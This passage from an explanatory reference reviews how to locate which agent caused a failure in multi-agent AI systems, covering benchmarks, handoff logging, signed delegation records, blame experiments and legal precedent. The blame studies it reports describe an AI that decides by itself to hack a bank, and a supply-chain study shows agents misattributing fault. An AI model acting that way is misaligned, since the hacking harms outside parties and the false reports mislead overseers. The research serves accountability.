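| Whole log at once | 7.6 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 5.3 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Binary search | 3.4 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| ECHO | 13.2 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
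| FALAT | 2.8 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| RCTA | 24.1 | 27.0 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 13.5 |

On the full benchmark, RCTA found 24.1% of the root steps, and the next best method, ECHO, found 13.2%. RCTA also had the highest step accuracy with every model in the smaller sample. The model mattered less than the method, at least among the four stronger models. Switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.6 Sol raised RCTA's accuracy by only three points. The same switch more than doubled the accuracy of reading the whole log at once, but GPT-5.6 Sol with that method still did worse than DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RCTA.

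Naming the role responsible is easier. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the full benchmark, RCTA was right 51.1% of the time and ECHO 27.5%. Always naming the most common culprit in each source, without reading any log, would have been right 40.3% of the time, more often than any of the five methods compared with RCTA. This guess has an unfair advantage because it uses frequencies from the test data. Still, a program that blames the booking agent in most travel failures may only have learned that booking agents are often to blame.

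RCTA's results also vary when it is repeated on the same logs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran it three times on 30 logs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its accuracy was 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%. Any two repetitions identified the same step in only 50.0% to 56.7% of the logs, so a developer who repeated the analysis could easily get a different answer.

RCTA misses some root steps because its search doesn't retrieve them, and others because the model fails to identify them among the retrieved excerpts. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 200 runs, the excerpts included the root step in 63.0% of runs, but RCTA named it in only 28.0%. So even when the excerpts included the root step, the model chose another step or gave no valid answer more than half the time.

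### Does it help to see the instruction?

Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran one experiment that bears directly on whether a program can recognise an inherited error. They switched off parts of RCTA one at a time, again using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 200 runs. These include the 80 runs with logged handoffs, and a handoff was the root in 41 of those 80.

| Version of RCTA | Root in a handoff (41 runs) | Root elsewhere (39 runs) |
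|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51.2% | 28.2% |
| Without the handoff text | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Without the guided comparison | 31.7% | 28.2% |

When the instruction was the root, removing the handoff text lowered accuracy by 26.8 percentage points, or 11 runs. When the root lay elsewhere, removing the text did not lower accuracy. In the 41 runs where the instruction was the root, the share of valid answers that named a step after the real root rose from 40% with the handoff text to 60% without it. A program without access to what the recipient was told apparently tends to blame a later step.

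Removing the guided comparison lowered the model's score by 19.5 points. The model still received the text of the instructions, but not the directions for working backwards from execution to instruction. Having the instruction in the prompt seems not to be enough if the model isn't told what to do with it. This effect is less certain than the effect of removing the text, with a p-value of 0.077 before any correction, compared with 0.0034.

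Zhang, Feng and colleagues call these subgroup results exploratory. Across all 200 runs, removing the handoff text lowered accuracy from 28.0% to 24.5%, but neither this nor any other removal had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 9 or 10 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. All 80 runs also came from the same kind of three-agent team.

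The published figures give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. Over the whole sample, RCTA got seven fewer answers right without the handoff text. It got 11 fewer right in the 41 runs with a faulty instruction and the same number right in the other runs with handoffs, so it must have got four more right in the remaining 120. Those runs had no marked handoffs to remove, so the gain of four is most likely noise. The loss of 11 came from fewer runs and is considerably larger, so I think the benefit of the handoff text is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

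### Other ways to separate inherited errors from new ones

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe a program that draws up explicit constraints for a run, tests each step against them, and records every violation with its evidence. A language model then uses this record to pick the critical step. They report an average improvement of 75% over earlier methods in locating that step. They also released 170 annotated runs from 11 kinds of task.

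One constraint on the Lyon trip might be a three-night stay. In case A, both the planner's message and the booking would violate it. The judge would see two well-documented violations in the right order in the record, but would still have to recognise that the booking agent had inherited the error.

Liao and colleagues try to distinguish inherited errors from new ones before choosing any suspects. Their method starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces the information used there back to its sources. A language model then reads the traced steps in chronological order and notes where an error enters, spreads, changes or disappears. The method also searches separately for loops in which agents keep trying without progress. For each loop, the model checks whether an instruction was wrong or unclear, or whether the recipient failed to carry out a valid one.

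On Who&When, the method found the exact step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 50.0% of the CaptainAgent runs with GPT-4o. Newer models did worse:

| Model | Magentic-One runs | CaptainAgent runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 25.9% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 40.5% |

GPT-4o is probably not really the best judge of the four. The prompts may suit it better because it is the method's default model. The method's lead over earlier methods is also small on the Magentic-One runs (3.45 percentage points, or two of 58 logs), and many of the rival scores come from other papers. Without the search for loops, accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%, so comparing an instruction with repeated attempts to follow it seems useful there. But the scores measure only whether the method names the right agent and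 step, which it can do without correctly explaining whether the instruction was unclear or the recipient ignored it.

Other researchers train a model to find the faulty step. *AgenTracer* learned from runs labelled through replay and injected faults, and its model of 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that treats the steps before and after an action separately. The earlier steps help to show whether the action was wrong, and the later ones show what it led to. In its main test, ASCon found the faulty step in 63.3% of cases, compared with 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 23.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash. A trained model has probably seen runs much like the ones in such a test, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would do on long natural failures.

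Perhaps the most direct approach is to judge each agent only against what it received. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this for deep-research systems, in which several agents search the web and write a report with citations. The method starts with a faulty sentence in the final report and compares it with the inputs of the agent that wrote it. If the inputs don't support the sentence, the agent made it up. Otherwise, the method checks whether the inputs had citations and whether the agent carried them over. If the agent passes every check, the method repeats these checks on the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continues back until it finds a fault or reaches an original document.

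People find this narrower question easier. For each of 50 sentences, two annotators from a pool of four independently compared the sentence with the agent's inputs. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71. The automatic method, which uses GPT-5 mini as its judge, matched the final human verdict on 76% of the sentences. But the method assumes that every agent's inputs are correct. An agent that faithfully repeats an obvious falsehood, with its citation, passes the test, so the method can't detect when an agent failed to correct an error in its inputs.

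Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the faults in the final reports of AI-Q, one of the three systems they studied, to the orchestrator, which writes the reports. Most were citation problems. But when they sampled each agent's work separately, they found errors in 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences and 70.8% of those by the research agent, which writes notes for the orchestrator.

One explanation is that many of the research agent's sentences never reach the report. Another is that the method works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds. If the research agent invents a statistic and cites a source for it, and the orchestrator repeats the statistic without the source, the method blames the orchestrator for dropping the citation and stops before reaching the invented statistic. *LongRCA Bench* looks for the earliest unrepaired error, so it would more likely blame the research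 agent.

Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. The share of claims with proper support rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, but the standard errors were more than three points, so this is modest evidence of an improvement. The orchestrator's share of the remaining faults fell to 77.0%, and the research agent's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. Some of that rise occurred because the shares must add up to 100%. The rest may be errors by the research agent that had been hard to see because of the orchestrator's mistakes.

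## What must a handoff record so that blame can be settled?

Many logs show what each agent wrote but not what it had received. Suppose the log of a failed Lyon booking has only two lines:

| Step | Recorded output |
|---|---|
| 1 | The planner reports that it has passed the hotel request to the booking agent |
| 2 | The booking agent reports that it has booked two nights in Lyon for €280 |

The user wanted three nights. If the planner asked for two, the booking agent inherited the error, as in case A. If the planner asked for three and the booking agent misread the message, the booking agent introduced the error. These two log lines fit both explanations, so reading them more carefully won't show which is true.

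A log that includes the planner's message is better, but it can still mislead. The software connecting the agents may have shortened the message, or added a standing instruction to offer two-night weekend packages, before the booking agent received it. An investigator who read "three nights" in the planner's output would blame the booking agent for a change that neither agent made.

### How much do the missing inputs matter?

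*Seeing the Whole Elephant* presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. For each step, the benchmark records the agent's inputs (everything it received before it acted) and outputs (its messages and tool results). It also records metadata about the whole run, including the task, each agent's standing instructions and tools, and the design of the system.

Chen and colleagues hid parts of this record and tested how well GPT-4o could still find the responsible agent and step. The model looked up individual steps as needed in one method and read the whole record at once in the other. The table gives accuracy in percent.

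| Information available | Looking up steps: agent | Looking up steps: exact step | Whole record: agent | Whole record: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 30 | 62 | 28 |
| No metadata | 57 | 23 | 55 | 21 |
| No inputs | 56 | 19 | 54 | 18 |
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 | 51 | 16 |

The rise from 17% to 30% is a gain of 13 percentage points, which the paper describes in relative terms as a 76% improvement. Accuracy in naming the agent rose 12 points, from 54% to 66%. Metadata was nearly as useful as inputs, probably because an investigator needs to know each agent's job before deciding whether it failed at it.

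The human annotators had seen the full records, so a method with less information was bound to agree with them less often. In addition, 44 of the runs came from a single coding agent whose internal modules the benchmark treats as separate components, and the paper doesn't report results for handoffs separately. But the finding fits the *LongRCA Bench* experiment, in which hiding the handoff text halved accuracy on faulty instructions.

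Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 Who&When failures (about 39), developers cannot reliably assign blame from logs that record only the agents' outputs. For one such failure, they reran the original system to restore the missing inputs, and this removed most of the ambiguity. Rerunning isn't ideal, because an agent may not receive exactly the same inputs the second time.

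Replay improved accuracy less than the inputs did. When the investigating model had the correct answer to the task, replay raised accuracy in finding the exact step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs. Without the answer, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%. The method selects up to three suspect steps, changes the input to each one to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and examines the next three steps. It doesn't finish the run, because the researchers had found that correcting one step often failed to rescue a long task. A successful replay therefore shows that the agent behaved better over those three steps, but doesn't establish that the error was decisive.

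Early mistakes are hard to find even with a full record. In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 52% when it came in the last third of the run and 8% when it came in the first third, where planning errors tend to occur.

### What is an agent's own account of fault worth?

When the agents belong to different companies, an investigator may have to rely on the reports the agents filed. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested such reports in a simulated supply chain of six agents, which handled a product in turn from the certification of raw materials to delivery to a shop. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five links, equally often at each. Some defects were inconsistencies, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier figures, and others were missing records that were required. Each agent reported whether it saw a problem and, if so, where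 the problem had probably begun.

The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models from 2025. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 mini blamed the first link in about 95% of cases, wherever the defect had entered. Its accusations carried only 0.046 of about 2.3 available bits of information about the true origin, while Claude Haiku 4.5's carried 0.715. Agents that raised an alarm could leave the origin blank, but did so only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time.

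Arslan traced the agents' apparent bias toward their own companies to the defect's position in the chain. When every link belonged to a different company, GPT-4.1 mini found the origin in 6.1% of cases if it lay with the agent's own company and 37.2% if it lay elsewhere. But even when one company ran all six links, the accuracy of the agent just after the defect ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the defect was. The agents seem to have followed fixed patterns in assigning blame rather than protecting their companies. They had not made the mistakes themselves, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would admit its own error.

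Arslan then asked another model, Qwen3-30B, to act as an auditor and find the error's origin from the agents' reports. In 95% of cases, it chose an origin that one of the agents had suggested. To measure the effect of these suggestions, Arslan deleted the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from each report and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the auditor's accuracy in percent, split by whether any agent had named the true origin.

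| What the auditor read | GPT-4.1 mini agents, none named it | GPT-4.1 mini agents, at least one named it | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, none named it | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, at least one named it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 4.1 | 70.5 | 8.7 | 80.6 |
| Reports without the suspected origin | 45.2 | 55.7 | 35.4 | 71.6 |
| The original documents | 60.3 | 76.7 | 69.4 | 69.1 |

When none of the GPT-4.1 mini agents had named the true origin, the auditor did far worse with their full reports than it would have by guessing at random among the five possible links. Removing the suspected origin from the reports raised the auditor's accuracy by 41 points in those cases, but lowered it by 15 points when an agent had named the true origin. On these figures, removing the suspected origin improves overall accuracy if the agents miss the true one more than about a quarter of the time. The GPT-4.1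 mini agents missed it in 59% of cases and the Claude agents in 27%, so only the GPT-4.1 mini agents' suggestions did much overall harm. A developer can estimate this rate for other agents by planting known errors in test runs.

A more capable auditor only partly solves the problem. In a smaller test where the GPT-4.1 mini agents had all missed the origin of the error, GPT-5 found it in 5.0% of cases when given their suggestions and 28.1% when not. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 13.5% and 52.5%. In a second simulation, of companies building and testing software, removing the suggestions helped even more when they were wrong and did no clear harm when they were right.

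The auditor also repeated false alarms. It blamed no one in 7,996 attempts on runs where there was no defect and no agent raised an alarm. When an agent had wrongly raised an alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with the GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with the Claude agents, even though its instructions allowed for the possibility that there was no defect.

These results call for caution because all the cases were artificial and the deletion test was an exploratory follow-up. The study's registered hypothesis, about the effect of telling agents they shared responsibility, failed. But the tests with newer auditors and in the software setting followed plans that Arslan fixed before collecting the data.

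An agent's verdict on who was at fault is therefore weak evidence by itself, though it can give an investigator a lead to check. The agent's observations are more useful. If the booking agent reports three nights in the request but two in the planner's message, an investigator can verify both. A system can keep observations and verdicts in separate fields, as Arslan suggests, and hide the verdicts until the auditor has formed its own view.

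### A minimal record

These findings suggest what to record at each handoff. The table is original to this reference, and each item in it supports at least one of the comparisons between the task, the instruction and the execution.

| Item | Comparison it makes possible | Example from Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction as sent | Instruction against task | The planner wrote "two nights" |
| The instruction as received | Execution against instruction | "Three nights" reached the booking agent, which booked two |
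| What else the recipient could see | Execution against task, from the recipient's position | The user's request was attached, so the agent could have noticed the mismatch |
| The constraints and the source of each | Instruction against task, and execution against task | "At most €450 in total" came from the user |
| Assumptions the recipient made | Execution against instruction, where the wording is unclear or silent | The agent took €160 to be the price of the whole stay |
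| Questions asked, with the answers | Instruction against task, after any clarification | The agent queried the number of nights and the planner confirmed two |
| Who had to check the work, and against what | Execution against task | The checker had to compare the booking with the user's request |

The first two items should be exact copies, because a summary can turn a firm limit into a preference. If the copies differ, the fault may lie in the software that carried the message. The source of a constraint matters because a booking agent that exceeds a limit the user set has harmed the user, while exceeding a limit the planner invented may do no harm.

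The record of what else the recipient could see should include its standing instructions and tools, since hiding this kind of information lowered accuracy in TraceElephant. These details also help establish whether the recipient could have caught the error and had a way to respond.

The system should record as much as it can automatically, rather than rely on the agents' reports. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and the language model, where it copied every request and response without changing the agents. Assumptions are harder to capture this way, because an agent may never write them down unless asked. Even when asked, an agent can give a false or incomplete list of its assumptions, much as it can blame the wrong link in the chain. But a list written before the booking is free of hindsight, and it can show when an error such as the misread €160 price entered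 the run.

### Signed delegation records

A record is less convincing when the company that keeps it may be to blame. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents was at fault, but each company controls its own log.

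Their proposal has the user's software, the agents and the outside services each record their own part, with a shared identifier to link the records. It also allows for a separate store, because an agent's record of itself can't prove to outsiders what it did. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has received the proposal as a draft but has not adopted it. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a meeting towards forming a working group on the subject, but the request was marked "Declined" on 6 July 2026.

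Several other proposals rely on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) starts with a signed record of what a person authorised and adds a signed entry for each handoff. Each signature covers all the earlier entries, so nobody can alter or remove one undetected.

In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) require both companies to sign a handoff between their agents. If only the recipient's company signed, someone who stole that company's key could invent a handoff from another company's planner. The second signature prevents this unless the thief has both keys. Their system also signs a hash of each output, a short code that changes if the text changes.

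*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) covers an earlier stage, before the agent starts. The user signs a list of permitted and forbidden actions, along with a hash of the instructions the operating company has given the agent. If the company later changes those instructions, the hash no longer matches. The permissions can't contain ordinary language, so they suit a ban on deleting files better than a wish for a hotel "somewhere central". Nelson's company, Authproof, offers the protocol as a hosted service.

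Other proposals attach the record to the credentials that give an agent access to a service. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes signed receipts for each handoff, and *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) adds a record of how the work was completed. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's payment protocol ties the user's signed permission to the contents of the transaction and returns a receipt.

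Few deployed agents have anything like this. Dalugoda cites a survey of 30 agent systems in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Existing permission systems handle a single handoff well, but *AI Identity* (2026) describes the proposals for longer chains as not yet ready for production.

Signatures can prove who sent which message, but not that the message was right. In case A, the user could sign a request for three nights, the planner a message asking for two, and the booking agent a two-night booking. Every signature would be valid, but the booking would still be wrong. The signatures would stop the planner's owner from claiming later that the planner had asked for three, but someone would still have to compare the message with the request.

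In Dalugoda's protocol, each signed entry contains a summary of the action, but the protocol can't detect when a legitimate agent writes a misleading one. A planner could add a valid entry that said only "passed on the hotel request", which would leave the investigator with the same problem as the two-line log. The protocol's first version also uses one key for the whole chain, so a signature shows that the key's holder recorded an entry but doesn't show that the named agent produced it.

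### Cost and privacy

Signing takes little time or storage. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks with signatures from both sides, which averaged 813.1 milliseconds, compared with 770.8 without any evidence. Much of that difference may be noise, because a simpler version with only the recipient's signature was slower still, at 826.2. Creating and checking the evidence took about 28 milliseconds, and the evidence took up about 2 kilobytes. All the agents ran on one machine, so the test left out network delays between companies. The sender's system must also be online to sign, and if it refuses or doesn't answer, the handoff fails.

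Storing full inputs takes more space, because agents often receive the whole conversation again with each model call. If each of 30 calls adds 1,000 tokens and repeats everything before it, the inputs total 465,000 tokens, of which only 30,000 are new. A system can avoid most of this repetition by storing each passage once and listing which passages each agent received.

Privacy is the harder problem, because a complete record of the Lyon booking would include the guest's name, travel dates and account details. TraceElephant avoided most of this risk by using public test tasks and a browser with no personal history, which a real booking service can't do. Sharing the record between companies could also reveal commercial secrets, or show a hotel's own booking agent the price limit that the planner had good reason to hide.

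Dalugoda notes that a signed record may count as personal data under European law, but deleting the person's identity from it makes the original signature impossible to verify. Using an arbitrary code instead of a name from the start avoids this, provided someone trustworthy knows whose code it is.

Companies could instead keep the full text themselves, exchange only hashes, and disclose the text if there is a dispute. A short entry such as "€450" needs random characters added before hashing, since otherwise anyone could try likely amounts until one matched. A hash can't show what the booking agent read if nobody has kept the text, so the companies would have to agree to keep it for at least as long as the user can ask for a refund.

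## Whom do people and courts hold responsible?

Even a complete record of a handoff does not determine who should be held responsible for the loss. Most people have a quick intuition about this, and courts settled similar questions about builders and brokers long before software agents existed.

### How people judge the one who instructs and the one who acts

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with participants from the UK and the US. Everyone read a version of the same invented story, in which an attack on hundreds of accounts costs a bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without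 that party.

In the first study, with 50 participants, a user named Henry Brown asked an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself to hack a bank. On average, participants gave the AI 78.4 points of blame and Brown 45.0. The AI may have received more blame because it acted last, because it chose the crime, or because only it broke a rule. In their written reasons, participants mentioned intent or foreseeability most often (26%), followed by autonomy (20%) and broken norms (18%).

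In the next two studies, an instructor gives the order and an executor hacks the bank. The studies varied the executor's freedom and then swapped the human and the AI. The table shows mean blame.

| Instruction | Instructor | Executor | Instructor's blame | Executor's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking the bank | Human | AI | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Make money by hacking the bank | AI | Human | 57.3 | 87.1 |
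| Make money | Human | AI | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Make money | AI | Human | 25.9 | 93.9 |

When a human gave the order, most of the blame moved to the AI once it could choose the method. Giving the AI more freedom than that made no clear difference. In one version, Brown only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI set the goal as well as the method. Its blame in that version was 73.2.

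A human received 20 to 40 points more blame than an AI in the same position. A human who followed an AI's explicit order to hack the bank received a blame score of 87.1, compared with 47.5 for an AI that followed a human's order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and an AI as a tool controlled by whoever instructs it.

Part of the shift between the two instructions may come from the wording. In the story with the explicit order, Brown is "a malicious user", while in the vaguer one he is "a user". The comparison between roles also uses participants from two separate rounds of recruitment. But the differences are large, and these details are unlikely to explain all of them.

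The ratings also don't follow the counterfactual test that most benchmarks use. When Brown ordered the hack, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI (24 and 22 out of 100), but they blamed him nearly twice as much as the AI.

### Two programs and a developer

The last of the five studies comes closest to a handoff between software agents. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which turned Brown's request into steps, and a tool that carried them out. When Brown had ordered the hack, he got 92.9 points of blame, the language model 48.1 and the tool 49.7. When he had asked only for money, he got 28.2, the language model 69.9 and the tool 79.3.

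In the second version, the language model had turned a harmless request into a crime and directed the tool step by step, but participants blamed the tool more. *LongRCA Bench* would probably identify the language model's instruction as the root step. However, hacking a bank is obviously wrong, while the booking agent in case A has no sign that "two nights" is a mistake. Carro and Lagnado cite Reuter and colleagues, who found that acting last hardly affects blame when the last actor broke no norm and an earlier one did. On that evidence, most people would probably blame the planner in case A.

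Splitting the AI in two also lowered Brown's blame, from 49.7 to 28.2, although his request was the same. Names and voices may have a similar effect. *Meet My Sidekick!* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented the head and the gripper of one robot as two characters, and its 36 participants could connect the robot's failures with the different characters. If a company gives each of its agents a name, customers may therefore blame the named agent.

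People do hold the software's maker responsible when someone draws their attention to it. In another study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer, who had either ignored a test showing that the AI could attack banks or skipped the tests altogether. Participants judged both developers about equally and said they had played a large part in causing the loss. Adding the developer barely changed the ratings of the AI but lowered Brown's, most clearly when he had asked only for money.

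### Can someone shed blame by delegating?

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame with money instead of ratings. Students in Zurich divided 20 points in groups of four. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the two receivers 1 each. A could instead hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one receiver could spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

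When A chose the unfair split directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated the choice and B chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 3.96 points from B and only 1.31 from A, even though A had allowed the unfair split and gained just as much from it as when choosing it directly.

A players saw the advantage of delegating, and 56% did so when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. Delegating was the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds, the punishments stayed much the same and delegation became more common.

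Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring responsibility by how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. Given the choices players actually made, that probability was about 39% before A moved and 40% after A delegated. By this report's calculation, A then bears about 2% of the responsibility and B the rest. Receivers still gave A a quarter of the punishment, perhaps because A could have guaranteed the fair split and chose not to.

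In another version, A could hand the choice to a computerised die but not to B. When the die produced the unfair split, receivers had nobody else to blame and took 2.98 points from A. That was more than twice what they took from A when B had made the choice, but less than the 4.64 points they took when A chose the unfair split directly.

An AI agent could be more like player B or the die. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study treated an AI that chose its own method more like another player, and blamed it heavily. But taking points from an AI compensates nobody. If courts assigned blame the same way, a company could reduce what it owed by leaving awkward choices to its AI agents.

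These experiments show how people react, and Carro and Lagnado call their own approach descriptive rather than normative. The results can help predict how jurors or angry customers will respond, and they have some bearing on the law because judges often rely on common sense when they pick one cause out of many. They can't establish who ought to bear a loss. People assigned different blame for the same act depending on whether a human or a machine performed it, and delegation protected people who had knowingly made an unfair result possible. All the stories and games also involved a deliberate wrong, while most faulty handoffs are honest mistakes.

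One pattern in the ratings makes sense, because whoever chooses the method has more control over what goes wrong and is therefore more responsible for it. American courts have made a similar distinction in disputes about building work.

### A builder who follows the owner's plans

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a contractor named Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard to the government's plans. The plans required him to rebuild part of a sewer that crossed the site, and specified the new section's location, dimensions and materials. He followed the plans, and the government accepted the sewer work.

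Neither side knew about a dam inside a connecting sewer. When heavy rain fell at high tide about a year later, the dam diverted water into the rebuilt section, and the pipe burst and flooded the excavation. Government officials had known for years that sewers in the area overflowed, but nobody had told Spearin. He refused to continue unless the government accepted responsibility, and the government cancelled the contract. Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875.

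The Court upheld a judgment of $141,180.86 for Spearin. It held that a contractor who must build to the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in those plans. The government had prescribed the sewer's design, and so had implicitly guaranteed that a sewer built that way would be adequate. The rule is still in use, and a federal appeals court quoted it from *Spearin* in 2025, in *Balfour Beatty Construction v. GSA*.

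This rule applies to case A. The planner's "two nights" corresponds to the faulty plan, and the booking agent followed it. If a human travel clerk had sent the same message to a human booking clerk, the booking clerk's employer could argue that the side that wrote the instruction should bear the loss.

Spearin's contract also required him to inspect the site and check the plans. The government relied on those clauses, but the Court rejected its argument. Spearin had to report any discrepancies he discovered, but he didn't have to judge whether the design would serve its purpose. A general line in the booking agent's standing instructions, such as "check all details", would likewise be a weak reason to hold it responsible for the planner's mistake. There is a stronger reason to hold a checker responsible, because its whole job is to compare the booking with the request.

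The protection depends on how much the owner prescribes. Someone who promises a result for a fixed price normally bears the cost of unforeseen difficulties, and the Court said the risk might have been Spearin's if the contract had not included the sewer. If the planner had attached the user's request and written "book whatever hotel this traveller needs", the booking agent would have taken on the job of meeting the traveller's needs, and a stay that was a night too short would have been its own mistake.

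When Spearin discovered that his instructions were dangerous, he also responded as a recipient should. He reported the problem, stopped, and asked the other side to decide. The Court held that he didn't have to continue at his own risk.

### A defect that anyone would notice

The New York Court of Appeals set out a limit to this protection in *Ryan v. Feeney & Sheehan Building Co* (1924). A building company had followed the government's plans to put up a canopy at an army storage depot. The braces met the building at too low an angle. In March 1919, the canopy fell after a heavy snowfall and killed Edward Ryan, a government employee.

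Under the court's rule, a builder may rely on the plans unless they are so clearly defective that an ordinary, prudent builder would realise that the work was dangerous and likely to cause injury. The building company in this case won. An expert had testified that the fault was obvious from the drawing, but he was looking at it after the accident. The court also held the company to the standard of a builder rather than an architect. The company's experience might have suggested a better design, but it wasn't responsible for choosing the design.

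The exception fits the version of case A in which the booking agent also receives the user's request. An ordinary booking clerk who read "three nights" in one place and "two nights" in the other would notice the discrepancy, so following the instruction would be a poor excuse. The Fort Lauderdale trip is more like the canopy, because the checker's mistake is obvious mainly to someone who knows the benchmark's pricing rule.

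*Ryan* was a claim for a death, and the court's wording is about danger and injury, so it applies to a lost hotel night only by analogy. Still, the court's two precautions are to judge recipients by the standards of their own trade and to ignore what only hindsight reveals. These are close to the conditions that Diao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues set for blaming a missed correction.

A builder who relies on the plans must also have followed them. In *Cusson v Hillier Group, Inc* (New York Appellate Division, 2015), a Cornell University employee injured by falling snow and ice sued the architects, who in turn made a claim against the roofing company. The plans called for model number 10 snow guards, and the architects alleged that the roofers had fitted number 30. The roofing company's former president testified that he had looked at the finished roof and seen the right guards. But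 when shown a number 30 guard, he admitted he couldn't tell whether it was the one his company had used.

The court held that the roofers could not have the claim dismissed without a trial, because they hadn't shown that they had followed the plans. It did not decide which guards were on the roof. The dispute is the legal counterpart of case B, in which the recipient departs from a correct instruction. It also shows why records matter, since a company that can't prove what its agent received and did may lose the defense that it followed instructions.

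### Human agents and their instructions

Builders work on their own account, whereas agency law covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as a broker who makes a booking in a client's name. The client is the principal, and the broker is an agent in the legal sense, meaning a person or company with authority to act for the principal. The table outlines the usual position in common-law countries. The Lyon examples were written for this reference.

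| What the agent does | Usual position between principal and agent | Example from Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | The principal bears the loss that the instruction causes | The agent books two nights as instructed (case A) |
| Exceeds the instruction | The agent must make good the loss | The agent spends €480 against a limit of €450 (case B) |
| Misreads an unclear instruction in a reasonable way | Much the same as following it | The agent takes "at most €450" to mean per night |
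| Misreads a clear instruction | Much the same as exceeding it | The agent takes "€450 for the whole stay" to mean per night |
| Carries out a sound instruction carelessly | The agent must make good the loss | The agent gets the guest's name wrong (case C) |

These rules are fairly close to the ones in *LongRCA Bench*. Anyone labeling errors for a benchmark has to decide whether the planner's wording or the agent's reading was the error. Agency law adds a useful test: whether the agent's reading was reasonable, given the wording and what the agent knew of the principal's wishes. If an agent had seen a user turn down every room above €150 a night, "€450 per night" would be hard to defend as a reasonable reading.

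A principal's liability to outsiders can differ from its rights against the agent. In case B, the hotel doesn't know about the €450 limit. If the user's side gave the hotel good reason to think that the agent had authority to book, the user may have to pay the hotel €480 and recover the extra €30 from the agent.

Following orders is also no defence when an agent wrongs an outsider. An employee who hacks a bank on the employer's orders is liable to the bank, and so is the employer. Carro and Lagnado's participants likewise heavily blamed a human for obeying an order.

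### Which company answers for a software agent?

A software agent isn't a legal person, so if one company runs the planner and another runs the booking agent, a dispute about which agent erred becomes one about which company pays. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products covers software, but it also requires that a manufacturer be "a natural or legal person", meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company.

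The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and they have been slow to do so. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026, and ten other states had published drafts. Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

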